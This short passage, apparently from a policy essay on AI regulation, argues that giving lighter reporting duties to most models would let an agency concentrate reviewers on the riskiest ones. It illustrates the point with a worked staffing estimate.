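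Light duties also save regulators' time. Suppose an agency needs 60 working days to review a model in full and three days to read a short report. Reviewing 200 models in full would take 12,000 working days, or about 55 people for a year. If 150 of the models had light duties, the agency would need about 16 people, who could spend most of their time on the 50 models most likely to be dangerous.
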